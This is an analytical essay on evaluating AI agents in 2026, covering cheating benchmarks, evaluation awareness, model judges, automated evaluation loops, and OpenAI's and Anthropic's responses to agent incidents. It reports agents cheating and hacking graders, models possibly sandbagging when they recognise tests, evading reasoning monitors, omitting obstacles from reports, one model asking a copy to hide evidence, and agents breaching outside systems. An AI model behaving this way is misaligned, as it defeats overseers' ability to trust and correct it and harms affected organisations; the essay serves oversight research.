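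Agents can also take shortcuts in open-ended work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, measures how often agents do freelance work to an acceptable standard. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that the best agents now do so on about a fifth of the tasks, up from 2.5% a year earlier. The center's researchers noticed that an agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. The center then built CheatBench, a benchmark of cheating, amid incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Gemini and DeepSeek models were at 75% and Grok at 78%.

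Gray Swan, an AI security company, published another comparison on 1 December 2026, according to the Albanian news report *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited the scoring in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, and that Gray Swan says it pays for these tests itself.

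OpenAI's result is encouraging after Sol, but it comes from a different test, so it doesn't show that cheating fell. Gray Swan also used only 25 scenarios. A model that never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios could still cheat in up to about 11% of similar ones, at 95% confidence.

Both comparisons are evidence against the idea that reward hacking simply rises with capability. Some of the strongest models had the lowest rates, and rates differed by a factor of ten or more between models of broadly similar strength. In Wang and Huang's terms, training may have lowered λ for some models even if the graders did not improve.

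### Whether a fix carries over to new tasks

Most of the evidence on this is indirect. Gui's result for Claude Opus 4.8 is the most hopeful, because the tasks were new and the model still didn't look for the answers. Whatever Anthropic changed seems to work beyond the public benchmarks where people first noticed the problem. However, Gui's tasks have the same format as SWE-bench, with a real project and a reported bug, and offer much the same temptation to look for the answers. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the model would fake a rendering or hide an unfavourable result in a market analysis.

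Bad habits can spread from one kind of task to another. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small open models in a simple setting where they could cheat, then tested them on LeetCode programming exercises. Of the solutions that passed the visible tests, 10% to 14% were hacks. The rate was higher on an easier set of programming problems, perhaps because it is also harder to cheat successfully on hard problems. Gui similarly believes the models in the November study learned to look for answers during training, in environments where the answers had leaked. That would explain why they kept looking when there was nothing to find, but Gui didn't train any models to test this.

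Changing an agent's instructions takes fewer resources than retraining it. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that a plain instruction such as "Do your own work" sometimes helps. Gui cites earlier audits in which naming the forbidden sources in the prompt reduced cheating, but cutting off internet access did not eliminate it.

*SpecBench* tested a prompting technique called retrospection and found that its effect depended on the task. On Kernel-Bench, two of the four settings cut the hacking rate from 78.5% to about 60%, and the other two did not help. The setting that worked best there raised the hacking rate on ALE-Bench, the set of programming contests, from 44.1% to 64.8%. A team that had tuned its prompt on Kernel-Bench alone would have released a change that increased hacking on other tasks. This doesn't show that a fix made in training would fail the same way, because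 a prompt is easier to tailor to one kind of task than training is.

A direct test would be to train a model against one kind of exploit, then measure it on kinds left out of the training. The developer would have to repeat the test for each new model, because the next round of training might reward something else.

### When a model recognises the test

A fix that works in every test may still not work in real use, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one of its training runs. METR observed what it called substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI later found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra,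 according to its safety report, which is quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. These measurements can miss awareness that a model does not express.

Suppose a model recognises a share *q* of its tests. It cheats at rate *a* when it recognises a test and at rate *b* otherwise. The measured rate is

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*,

but if the model never mistakes real work for a test, its rate in use is *b*. Let *b* be 5% and let the model never cheat when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, the measured rate is 4%, which is close to the truth. If a later version recognises 90%, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, though the model cheats as often as before in use. A model with a measured rate of 0.8%, like GPT-6.2 Astra's, could in principle cheat 8% of the time in use. There is no evidence that it does, but the low score cannot rule it out.

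Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one model Gui tested, reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and then used what it knew about benchmarks to look for the answer. If a model cheats more when it recognises a test, *a* is larger than *b*, and the test overstates how much the model cheats in use.

Recognising a test can also affect measurements of a model's capability. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than its predecessor on some biological tests, and Mowshowitz suspects that it recognised the tests and did less well than it could. The small drops could also be chance, and one outside group found large improvements in its own evaluation. If Mowshowitz is right, Astra's scores were too low, unlike Sol's, which were too high.

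Evaluators can compare runs in which a model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't. If it cheats equally often in both, that is some reassurance. But the two groups may contain different tasks, since artificial tasks are easier to recognise, and the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. More realistic tests would lower *q*, and observing real use would measure *b* directly.

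OpenAI monitored Sol inside the company and found misconduct, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared these incidents. It also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model on its written reasoning, because such training could have taught it to hide its intentions. By November, according to the safety report that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. It was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work.

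METR warned in June that it might become more worried if later models showed far less misconduct than Sol. Training would lower the measured rate whether it removed the misconduct or taught the model to hide it. METR thinks ordinary pre-release tests cannot distinguish the two, and that outside evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so. Its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, summarized in September 2026, did not try to settle this question. METR had ten working days of access, tested the model on five tasks to judge its effect on AI research, and did not assess its alignment.

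## AI models as designers and judges of evaluations

METR had time for five tasks in its ten working days with Claude Opus 5.5. AI models work faster than people and cost less, so developers already use them to write tests and grade results. If each generation of models can evaluate the next one well enough, evaluation could keep up with capability.

Developers also have a financial reason to hope AI models can design and judge evaluations. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that benchmarks cost more to build as models improve. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost about $100,000, which shocked many academics in 2024. Lee estimates that adding ten 160-hour tasks to METR's suite would cost more than twice as much for the human baselines alone.

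### Why checking can be easier than doing

Solving a hard sudoku can take an hour, but checking the completed grid takes a minute. The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this difference the asymmetry of verification in his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His "law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. A task is easy to verify if people agree on what a good answer is and if the check is quick, works on many answers at once, tracks quality closely, and can rank answers by how good they are. People can also create the asymmetry by writing an answer key or a set of tests in advance, which a program can then use to grade any number of attempts.

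The checker doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability *p*, and a judge accepts a share *T* of its good work and *F* of its bad work. The share of accepted work that is good is

*pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

If a judge accepts 90% of good work (*T*) and 20% of bad work (*F*), and the agent succeeds half the time, 82% of the accepted work is good. If a new model raises the agent's success rate (*p*) to 80%, 95% of the accepted work is good. Accepted work can therefore improve with the agent even if the judge stays the same. This is a good argument for closure, but it fails if the new agent's mistakes are harder to spot. If *F* rises to 60%, only 86% of the accepted work is good, little better than the 80% without a judge.

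Wei also gives examples where checking is no easier than doing the work. Verifying the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and reading someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing one's own. Fact-checking an essay can take much longer than writing it. In a market analysis, a judge can quickly compare a quoted sales figure with its source, but to find out whether the analysis has missed a competitor, it has to search the market again.

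Some work can't be judged soon after it is done. A new research direction, for example, may take years to prove useful. Other work is hard to judge because, as Lee points out, goals can change during a project and people may disagree afterwards about whether it went well. METR's time-horizon tasks mostly avoid such cases because a program has to score them.

Wei's law helps explain Epoch AI's warning that the acceleration it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to work that is harder to check. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR, which found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, similarly warned that the index behind its estimate measures easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement.

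### METR's tests of judgement

Designing an evaluation requires judgement about what is worth measuring, and no program can score the result. For the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR had models design new evaluations relevant to AI research, alongside the longer software tasks of its new suite. METR's researchers scored the evaluations. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's employees considered none of them useful.

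The same summary reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two results can both be true, because a design can meet a minimum standard without being one that METR's researchers would want to use. On that reading, models have improved at the task but METR can't yet delegate it to them. The labels can't be used to calculate a rate of improvement, because nobody knows how far apart "clearly below" and "borderline above" are, or how far above the bar a useful design would be.

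It would help to know how often people's designs are useful, since METR's own experts make mistakes too. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR removed 15 of its 170 original tasks and revised another 53, generally because the description was confusing, the task was easy to reward-hack or the scoring had errors. Thirteen of the revisions changed only the estimated human time, but even without those, METR removed or rewrote about a third of the suite. Its researchers could score human and AI designs together, without knowing which was which, to learn how much of the models' poor result comes from a high standard that many human designs would also miss.

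In another of METR's tests, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This task is closer to a model judge's job of assessing reasoning without an answer key. But a philosophical argument has no score independent of what people think of it, so a model with unusual but defensible opinions could lose marks. The result is therefore good evidence that models don't yet reproduce human judgement on such arguments, but weaker evidence that they reason badly about them.

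Models do better when a person has already decided what to measure. Anthropic's tool Bloom, released in December 2025, starts from a description of a behaviour, such as flattering the user. AI agents invent situations that might provoke it and run them, and a model judge then scores the transcripts. To test Bloom, Anthropic instructed ten versions of a model to misbehave, each in a different way, and Bloom distinguished nine of them from the ordinary model. On 40 transcripts that people had also scored, the best judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.86.

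Much of the successful AI help in the earlier cases was similarly narrow. Yu and colleagues used models to write stronger tests for bug repairs whose purpose was already known, and Aggarwal and Hu used them to find requirements missing from a task's description.

Help from AI models still speeds up the evaluation loop, because much of the work is writing test variants, running them and reading transcripts. People continue to choose what to test, and for a general-purpose agent, the list of things they have to consider keeps growing.

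### Agreement between judges

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 model judges with experts who had reviewed 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents. Even when the most precise judge called a run a success, the experts disagreed about 30% of the time. Those judges were early-2025 models, and newer models do better on some tasks. Aggarwal and Hu's pair of 2026 models caught 89% of the known unfair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. But that work involves finding a mismatch between two documents, which is easier than deciding whether a long run achieved its purpose. Li's three judges, also from 2026, still indicated upgrades that test results could not establish.

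A judge's scores can correlate highly with experts' scores and still produce the wrong pass rate. If the judge gives every report two points more than the experts do, the correlation is perfect, but some reports that deserve to fail will pass. Bloom's correlation of 0.86 is therefore better evidence for using its judge to rank transcripts than for any particular cut-off.

Judges can also favour models like themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. Suppose two agents each succeed on 80% of tasks, and a judge from the same model family as one of them accepts all their good work. If the judge also accepts 30% of the bad work from that agent and 10% from the other, the agents score 86% and 82%. That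 four-point difference is nearly three times the largest gap between adjacent entries in SWE-bench Verified's top ten.

Using a judge from another company should help, but perhaps less over time, because Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Two strong judges may agree because they are both right or because they have learned the same mistake.

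Suppose three judges assess 100 market analyses, of which 80 are sound and 20 reach a false conclusion. Judges A and B overrate confident writing and miss the same 15 false conclusions. Judge C is stricter and makes different mistakes.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound analyses accepted, of 80 | 80 | 80 | 72 |
| False conclusions caught, of 20 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| Correct verdicts, of 100 | 85 | 85 | 88 |
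| Estimated success rate (truly 80%) | 95% | 95% | 76% |
| Agreement with Judge A | | 100% | 79% |
| Kappa with Judge A | | 1.00 | 0.21 |

The kappa of 0.21 assumes that C catches four of the five false conclusions that A catches. A team that kept only judges with a kappa of at least 0.60, the threshold used for SharpInsight's questions, would keep A and B and discard C, the most accurate of the three. Agreement helps find vague questions, since two judges who disagree can't both be right. To find an error the judges share, the team needs some analyses whose quality it has established in another way.

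### When the agent is better than its judge

If a model evaluates its successor, the judge will often be weaker than the agent. It may still be a good judge of work that is easy to check. On harder work, a team can have experts grade a random sample and use their verdicts to correct the judge's average score.

If the judge can grade any number of results, the experts need to grade only a fraction 1 − *ρ*² of the results they would have to grade without the judge to estimate the agent's success rate equally precisely, where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and theirs. The table shows the effect for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, assuming the experts are always right.

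| Judge accepts good work | Judge accepts bad work | Judge is right | Expert checks needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 90% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 30% | 88% | 759 |
| 99% | 5% | 98.6% | 147 |

When an agent is right 90% of the time, a judge that approves everything is also right 90% of the time, but it saves experts no work. A judge that is right slightly less often but rejects most of the agent's bad work saves experts about a quarter of theirs.

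*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is right no more often than the agent it judges, no method of correcting its judgments can save more than half of the expert labels. For an agent that succeeds 99% of the time, a judge would have to be right more than 99% of the time to beat that limit. A judge that was adequate for last year's agent may therefore save far fewer labels on this year's, even if its accuracy hasn't fallen.

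This is a serious problem for the argument that each generation can evaluate the next, but it doesn't refute the argument, because the judge might have more time than the agent, access to the correct answer, or tools for testing the result. Those advantages are largest on the tasks that Wei considers easy to verify.

### Who checks an automated researcher

AI agents have also begun to fix the faults that evaluations reveal. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that automated researchers, AI agents that carry out research, had mitigated all ten of the failures they were assigned. If these repairs last, a developer could fix faults almost as quickly as it finds them, which would remove one of the slowest steps in the cycle of evaluation and repair.

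Even if the ten failures were a random sample, ten successes out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 74%. The ten may also have been easier to mitigate than average, because people have to be able to measure a failure before they ask an agent to reduce it. "Mitigated" can also mean that a failure became less common but still occurs.

The main question is who or what decided that each fix had worked. An automated researcher can try many fixes, which makes a weak test much less reliable. Suppose a test wrongly passes 20% of the fixes that don't work. If the agent makes ten independent attempts and none of them works, the chance that at least one passes is 89%. With a test that wrongly passes 1%, the chance is about 10%. The agent can end up with a fix that doesn't work simply by keeping whichever one passes, without trying to deceive anyone.

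The count of ten fixes would be convincing if people who had not worked on them confirmed them on examples the agents had not seen, and if the failures also became rarer in use. If another model judged the fixes using tests that the agents could run repeatedly, the count would mainly show that the agents could pass those tests. The checkers would also need to look for new failures, since a model that stops giving dangerous advice can also start refusing harmless requests.

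### Why one test has to stay outside the loop

A developer could automate the whole process by having one model write tasks, another do them and a third grade the results, with training improving all three. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, August 2026) describes five levels leading to this kind of automation. At L0, people judge each piece of work. At L1, they build reusable graders. At L2, the training signal no longer depends on human evaluation. At L3, models also generate their own tasks and environments. L4 is an idealised loop in which the model, rewards, tasks and environments all develop together.

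The levels record how much ongoing work people do, and a higher level doesn't imply a more capable or reliable model. Yang and colleagues see L4 as a possible route past the limits of human supervision, because a stronger model reveals new weaknesses, which can guide the next tasks. They also warn that the parts may adapt to one another while performance by independent standards stagnates or declines.

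One way this can happen is through rewards based on agreement. Some training methods give a model several attempts at a question and reward whichever answer is most common, so they need no answer key. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, then compares each attempt's reward *r* with those of the group:

advantage = (*r* − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose six of eight attempts give the same wrong answer and two give the right one. The six get a reward of 1 for matching the most common answer and the other two get 0, so the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each wrong attempt then has an advantage of +0.58, and each right one has −1.73, so training makes the model more consistent but less accurate. The same reward rule would have improved accuracy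 if most of the attempts had been right.

Voting also requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) notes that robots' movements can't be matched in this way, which is one reason a method that works for mathematics may not work for other tasks.

The choice of tasks can also mislead. Jiang measures an agent's progress by its average performance on a set of goals the agent doesn't control, so the agent can't improve its score by giving itself easier goals. In an invented example, an agent writes its own practice tasks and a model judge grades them correctly. At first the agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. An outside test always has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks.

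| Round | Easy share of practice tasks | Bad work the judge accepts | Score inside the loop | Score on the outside test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 57% | 55% |
| 2 | 80% | 5% | 77% | 55% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | 79% | 50% |

In round 2, the practice tasks get easier and the agent stays the same. In round 3, the judge becomes more lenient, while the agent's success rate on hard tasks falls to 10%. The loop's score rises in both rounds, and nothing inside the loop shows that the agent has become worse.

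Reading the agent's written reasoning may not solve this either, because training can change how the agent writes it. METR trained four reasoning models on a small number of examples of following instructions about their reasoning. Their average score for controlling their reasoning on a different set of tasks rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. That is still low, but it shows that training done for another purpose can weaken the reasoning as evidence for judges.

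Neither the agent nor anything trained with it must be able to change the outside test's tasks or grading. People will eventually have to replace the test, since fixed benchmarks leak, saturate and become outdated. They can do so as long as they run the old and new agents on both versions.

Developers also have to use the test sparingly. If a developer tries 20 versions of an agent on a 100-task test, and each version succeeds on half of such tasks on average, the highest-scoring version will get about 59% by luck. A developer who keeps choosing versions this way has made the test part of the development process, even if no model has trained on it.

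A test isn't sound just because people do the grading. According to Infobae, Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, and METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them. Real-world outcomes, such as a crash or a refund that the bank reverses, can be better evidence when they arrive soon enough. For a market analysis, the best available test may be a review by a careful expert who doesn't know which version of the agent wrote it.

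The amount of expert time needed depends on the judge. Without a judge, experts would have to check about 860 randomly chosen analyses to measure a 90% success rate to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. At an hour each, that is about five months of full-time work. With the best judge in the earlier table, they would have to check about 130, which would take three weeks. They would have to repeat this for each new version of the agent.

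## How fast findings changed decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic

Even a correct evaluation of an agent's work improves nothing until the developer acts on it. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic entered computer systems without permission. Enough dates are public to estimate how many days each company took to discover the intrusions and respond.

### From incident to discovery

On 18 June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Detection took between 44 and 74 of those days, more than half of the delay. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it could consider the incident in its decision, but it had not yet told the government.

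OpenAI was much quicker to discover its part in the breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, which may have helped OpenAI trace it. Many agent failures, such as the shop's wrong refunds, don't harm anyone with a security team that could detect and report them.

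On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The disclosure came at least 91 days after the earliest incident. Detection may have taken less time, since Anthropic may have known about the incidents for part of that period.

| Incident | Began | Company knew after | Later step | Days from incident to that step |
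|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 44 to 74 days | OpenAI told the government, 10 September | 84 |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 9 days | OpenAI announced a training pause, 18 August | 38 |
| Anthropic's tests | April | at most 120 days | Anthropic announced changes, 31 August | 123 to 152 |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | at most 5 days | OpenAI announced a wider pause, by 25 September | at most 5 |

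Delays like these tend to look shorter than they are because the table can include only incidents that somebody has discovered. If an agent did something in June that nobody notices until the following year, that long delay is missing from the table.

### What the companies stopped

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some model development for two weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. The 38 days in the table overstate how long OpenAI took to act, because the pause began before the company announced it. OpenAI also restricted its researchers' systems, which changed the mix of tasks behind its workplace success rates. METR's *Featured Research* dates the group's outside investigation of the agents' behaviour to 26 August. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly seeking information about how the evaluation scored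 them, a motive close to reward hacking.

The pause in September was broader. OpenAI attributed it to an agent in a training run that had got around limits on its internet access on 20 September. The company stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed government websites. OpenAI reacted within five days if the September event caused the pause, but took 99 days if the Medicare access did.

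OpenAI also held back a finished model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that in late September the company said GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. This is the best evidence that findings change decisions, because OpenAI acted before customers had the model and against its commercial interest. It was competing with Anthropic for business customers and raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. On 3 September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said the company must be willing to slow down or withhold further scaling when it isn't confident enough about safety. Within four weeks it had paused training and withheld a release.

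Anthropic announced its changes on 31 August, 32 days after it disclosed the incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Halting the evaluations prevents a repeat of the same accident, but until they resume, Anthropic learns less about what its models would do in them. Its response will be incomplete until it is running the evaluations again in a safer form.

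### Whether GPT-6.2 Astra was fixed

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about 50 days after it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The published evidence of a repair is less direct than success on the cases that GPT-6.1 Astra got wrong, which would be the clearest sign.

According to the safety report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The comparison is with the model OpenAI released in September, not with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it withheld. If GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its authorisation, GPT-6.2 Astra would have reversed that decline, but only to roughly the level that OpenAI had already accepted.

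It is also uncertain how good that standard was. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. But on 9 September, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also clarified which tests it had built after training the model, since good behaviour on tests that resemble the training may not carry over to other situations.

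GPT-6.1 Astra's other weakness was in how it reported its work, and GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles. An agent can do this without exceeding its authority. For example, it might tell the shop that it has processed all of the day's refunds when the payment system had rejected three. The omission also slows the feedback loop, since the shop would have to find the three failed payments some other way.

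Mowshowitz argues that similar scores are a sign that developers are falling behind, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra's greater evaluation awareness gives his argument some support. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released externally that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. A more capable agent that oversteps as often as a weaker one could do more damage each time. But keeping the rate of misconduct steady while agents take on harder work is also progress, and the scores cannot show whether developers are better described as falling behind or making progress.

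Before the release, OpenAI did act on one fault it found. Both new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, had become easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering forbidden requests, so OpenAI adjusted when they refuse. Mowshowitz considers this only a partial remedy.

Bloomberg reports that OpenAI resumed training after cutting off its models' internet access. The restriction makes another incident during training less likely, whether or not the models have changed. But a customer's agent often needs the internet to do its job, and safe behaviour offline is limited evidence of how the agent will behave online. The restriction also removes some situations in which OpenAI might have seen the problem.

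An autumn in which no incidents came to light would not have settled the matter either. If incidents still took as long to surface as the Medicare access did, by 17 November OpenAI would have known only about those from before 4 October, or perhaps only those from before early September. The 20 September incident came to light within days, which may mean that monitoring had improved, but it may also have been easier to spot because it happened in a training run that OpenAI was watching.

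OpenAI could test this directly by running the withheld model and its replacement on the same new tasks and counting how often each exceeds its authority. If the true rates were 2% and 1%, it would need about 2,300 independent runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large AI company could automate that many runs, but the grader would have to be accurate enough to count such rare events.

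### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

An outside review can look for a problem before an incident causes damage. METR carried out an unusually deep review at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because a sudden acceleration could produce dangerous capabilities before anyone had prepared for them. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

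Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, which works out to roughly half a year of one person's time. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Anthropic also supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic declined to provide data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

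METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast afterwards. At that ratio, a gain of 10 points a year, for example, would become 19.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with before | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, METR's main analysis | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
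| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the scores | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | |
| Anthropic's own earlier figure, in its report on Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 | 1.3 to 3 |

The 95% interval allows for chance variation under one method, but not for the possibility that another method would be better. Some alternatives lower the estimate to 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration. METR's overall judgement also draws on the interviews and on internal data that it could not publish. Even with that evidence the team disagreed, but most of those involved settled on about twice the earlier pace, according to METR's text, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

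METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The estimate is the recent pace divided by the earlier one, so a faster earlier pace lowers it. In the invented example, if the normal pace before October 2025 had been 13.5 points a year, the same recent pace of 19 would be only 1.4 times as fast.

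METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. It is much less sure what happens next. It saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. A review half as long might have reached a different conclusion about them.

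### Models that finished training during the review

Anthropic kept training models while METR carried out its review. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports when three internal models covered by the review finished training. Model 2 finished in July, before METR arrived, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. An eleven-week review therefore takes longer than the typical gap between these models.

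METR partly overcame this by working inside the company, where it could add new models to its analysis as results came in. Infobae reports that METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku report because it includes data from unreleased models. Reviewers limited to public models would have had older evidence. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could still have seen a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

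If progress has sped up, a review that takes the same time as before also falls further behind. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, as much progress happened during METR's 78 days at Anthropic as would previously have taken 148 days. The judgement range for that pace puts the equivalent at between 101 and 234 days.

The findings came too late to affect whether Anthropic finished training these three models. On 12 September, during the review, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The training dates suggest that Anthropic's concern about acceleration did not halt its work on new models that autumn, though a company can favour a joint slowdown and still decline to stop alone.

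### Anthropic's August report and the factor of two

Anthropic published its own assessment two days into METR's review, or slightly earlier. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (14 August 2026) reports that the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", since a speed-up of 1.1 is also less than two.

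Anthropic's public statement may still have been correct. It was about the effect of AI, whereas METR's 1.9 measures the speedup from all causes. If the earlier pace was 1 and AI caused 80% of the increase to 1.9, AI added 0.72, and the pace without it would have been 1.18. AI would then have made progress about 1.6 times as fast. With a total speedup of 3, the same calculation gives 2.1. Both figures leave out any help AI was already giving before October 2025, so they are probably too low.

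According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR nevertheless said publicly that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that by her reading Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

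An early-warning threshold is useful only if someone notices early that it has been crossed. METR published its doubts about the July models 113 days after the date in question, by which time Anthropic had trained at least two more. Anthropic's staff had the relevant figures by August, so most of this delay affected outsiders. The company could have acted sooner, but the late public report gave others less reason to ask whether it should.

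Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, had the formal power to request an external review of the August report but had not done so.

An earlier round had worked better in some respects. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it expected the company to revise the public version along the lines discussed in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published on 8 May. The updated review also recommended larger and more detailed staff surveys, and more use of leading indicators. The private report contained such indicators by August, but in October METR still had little better than informal polls to show how staff judged their own speed.

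### What outsiders can check

Anthropic gave METR access on the condition that it could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR could also publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would have helped readers judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

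Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up too. The concern about competitors is a serious safety argument, because publishing methods for faster AI research could worsen the risk that METR was investigating. It is also convenient for a company about to sell shares to the public, and readers can't tell how much of the redacted material each reason would justify removing.

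METR acknowledges that the public has to rely too heavily on METR's judgement for a question this important. The evidence is ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so another competent team might reach a different estimate from the same data. Outsiders can compare benchmark scores for released models, but they can't check the internal results that raised the estimate or the evidence behind METR's view of future progress.

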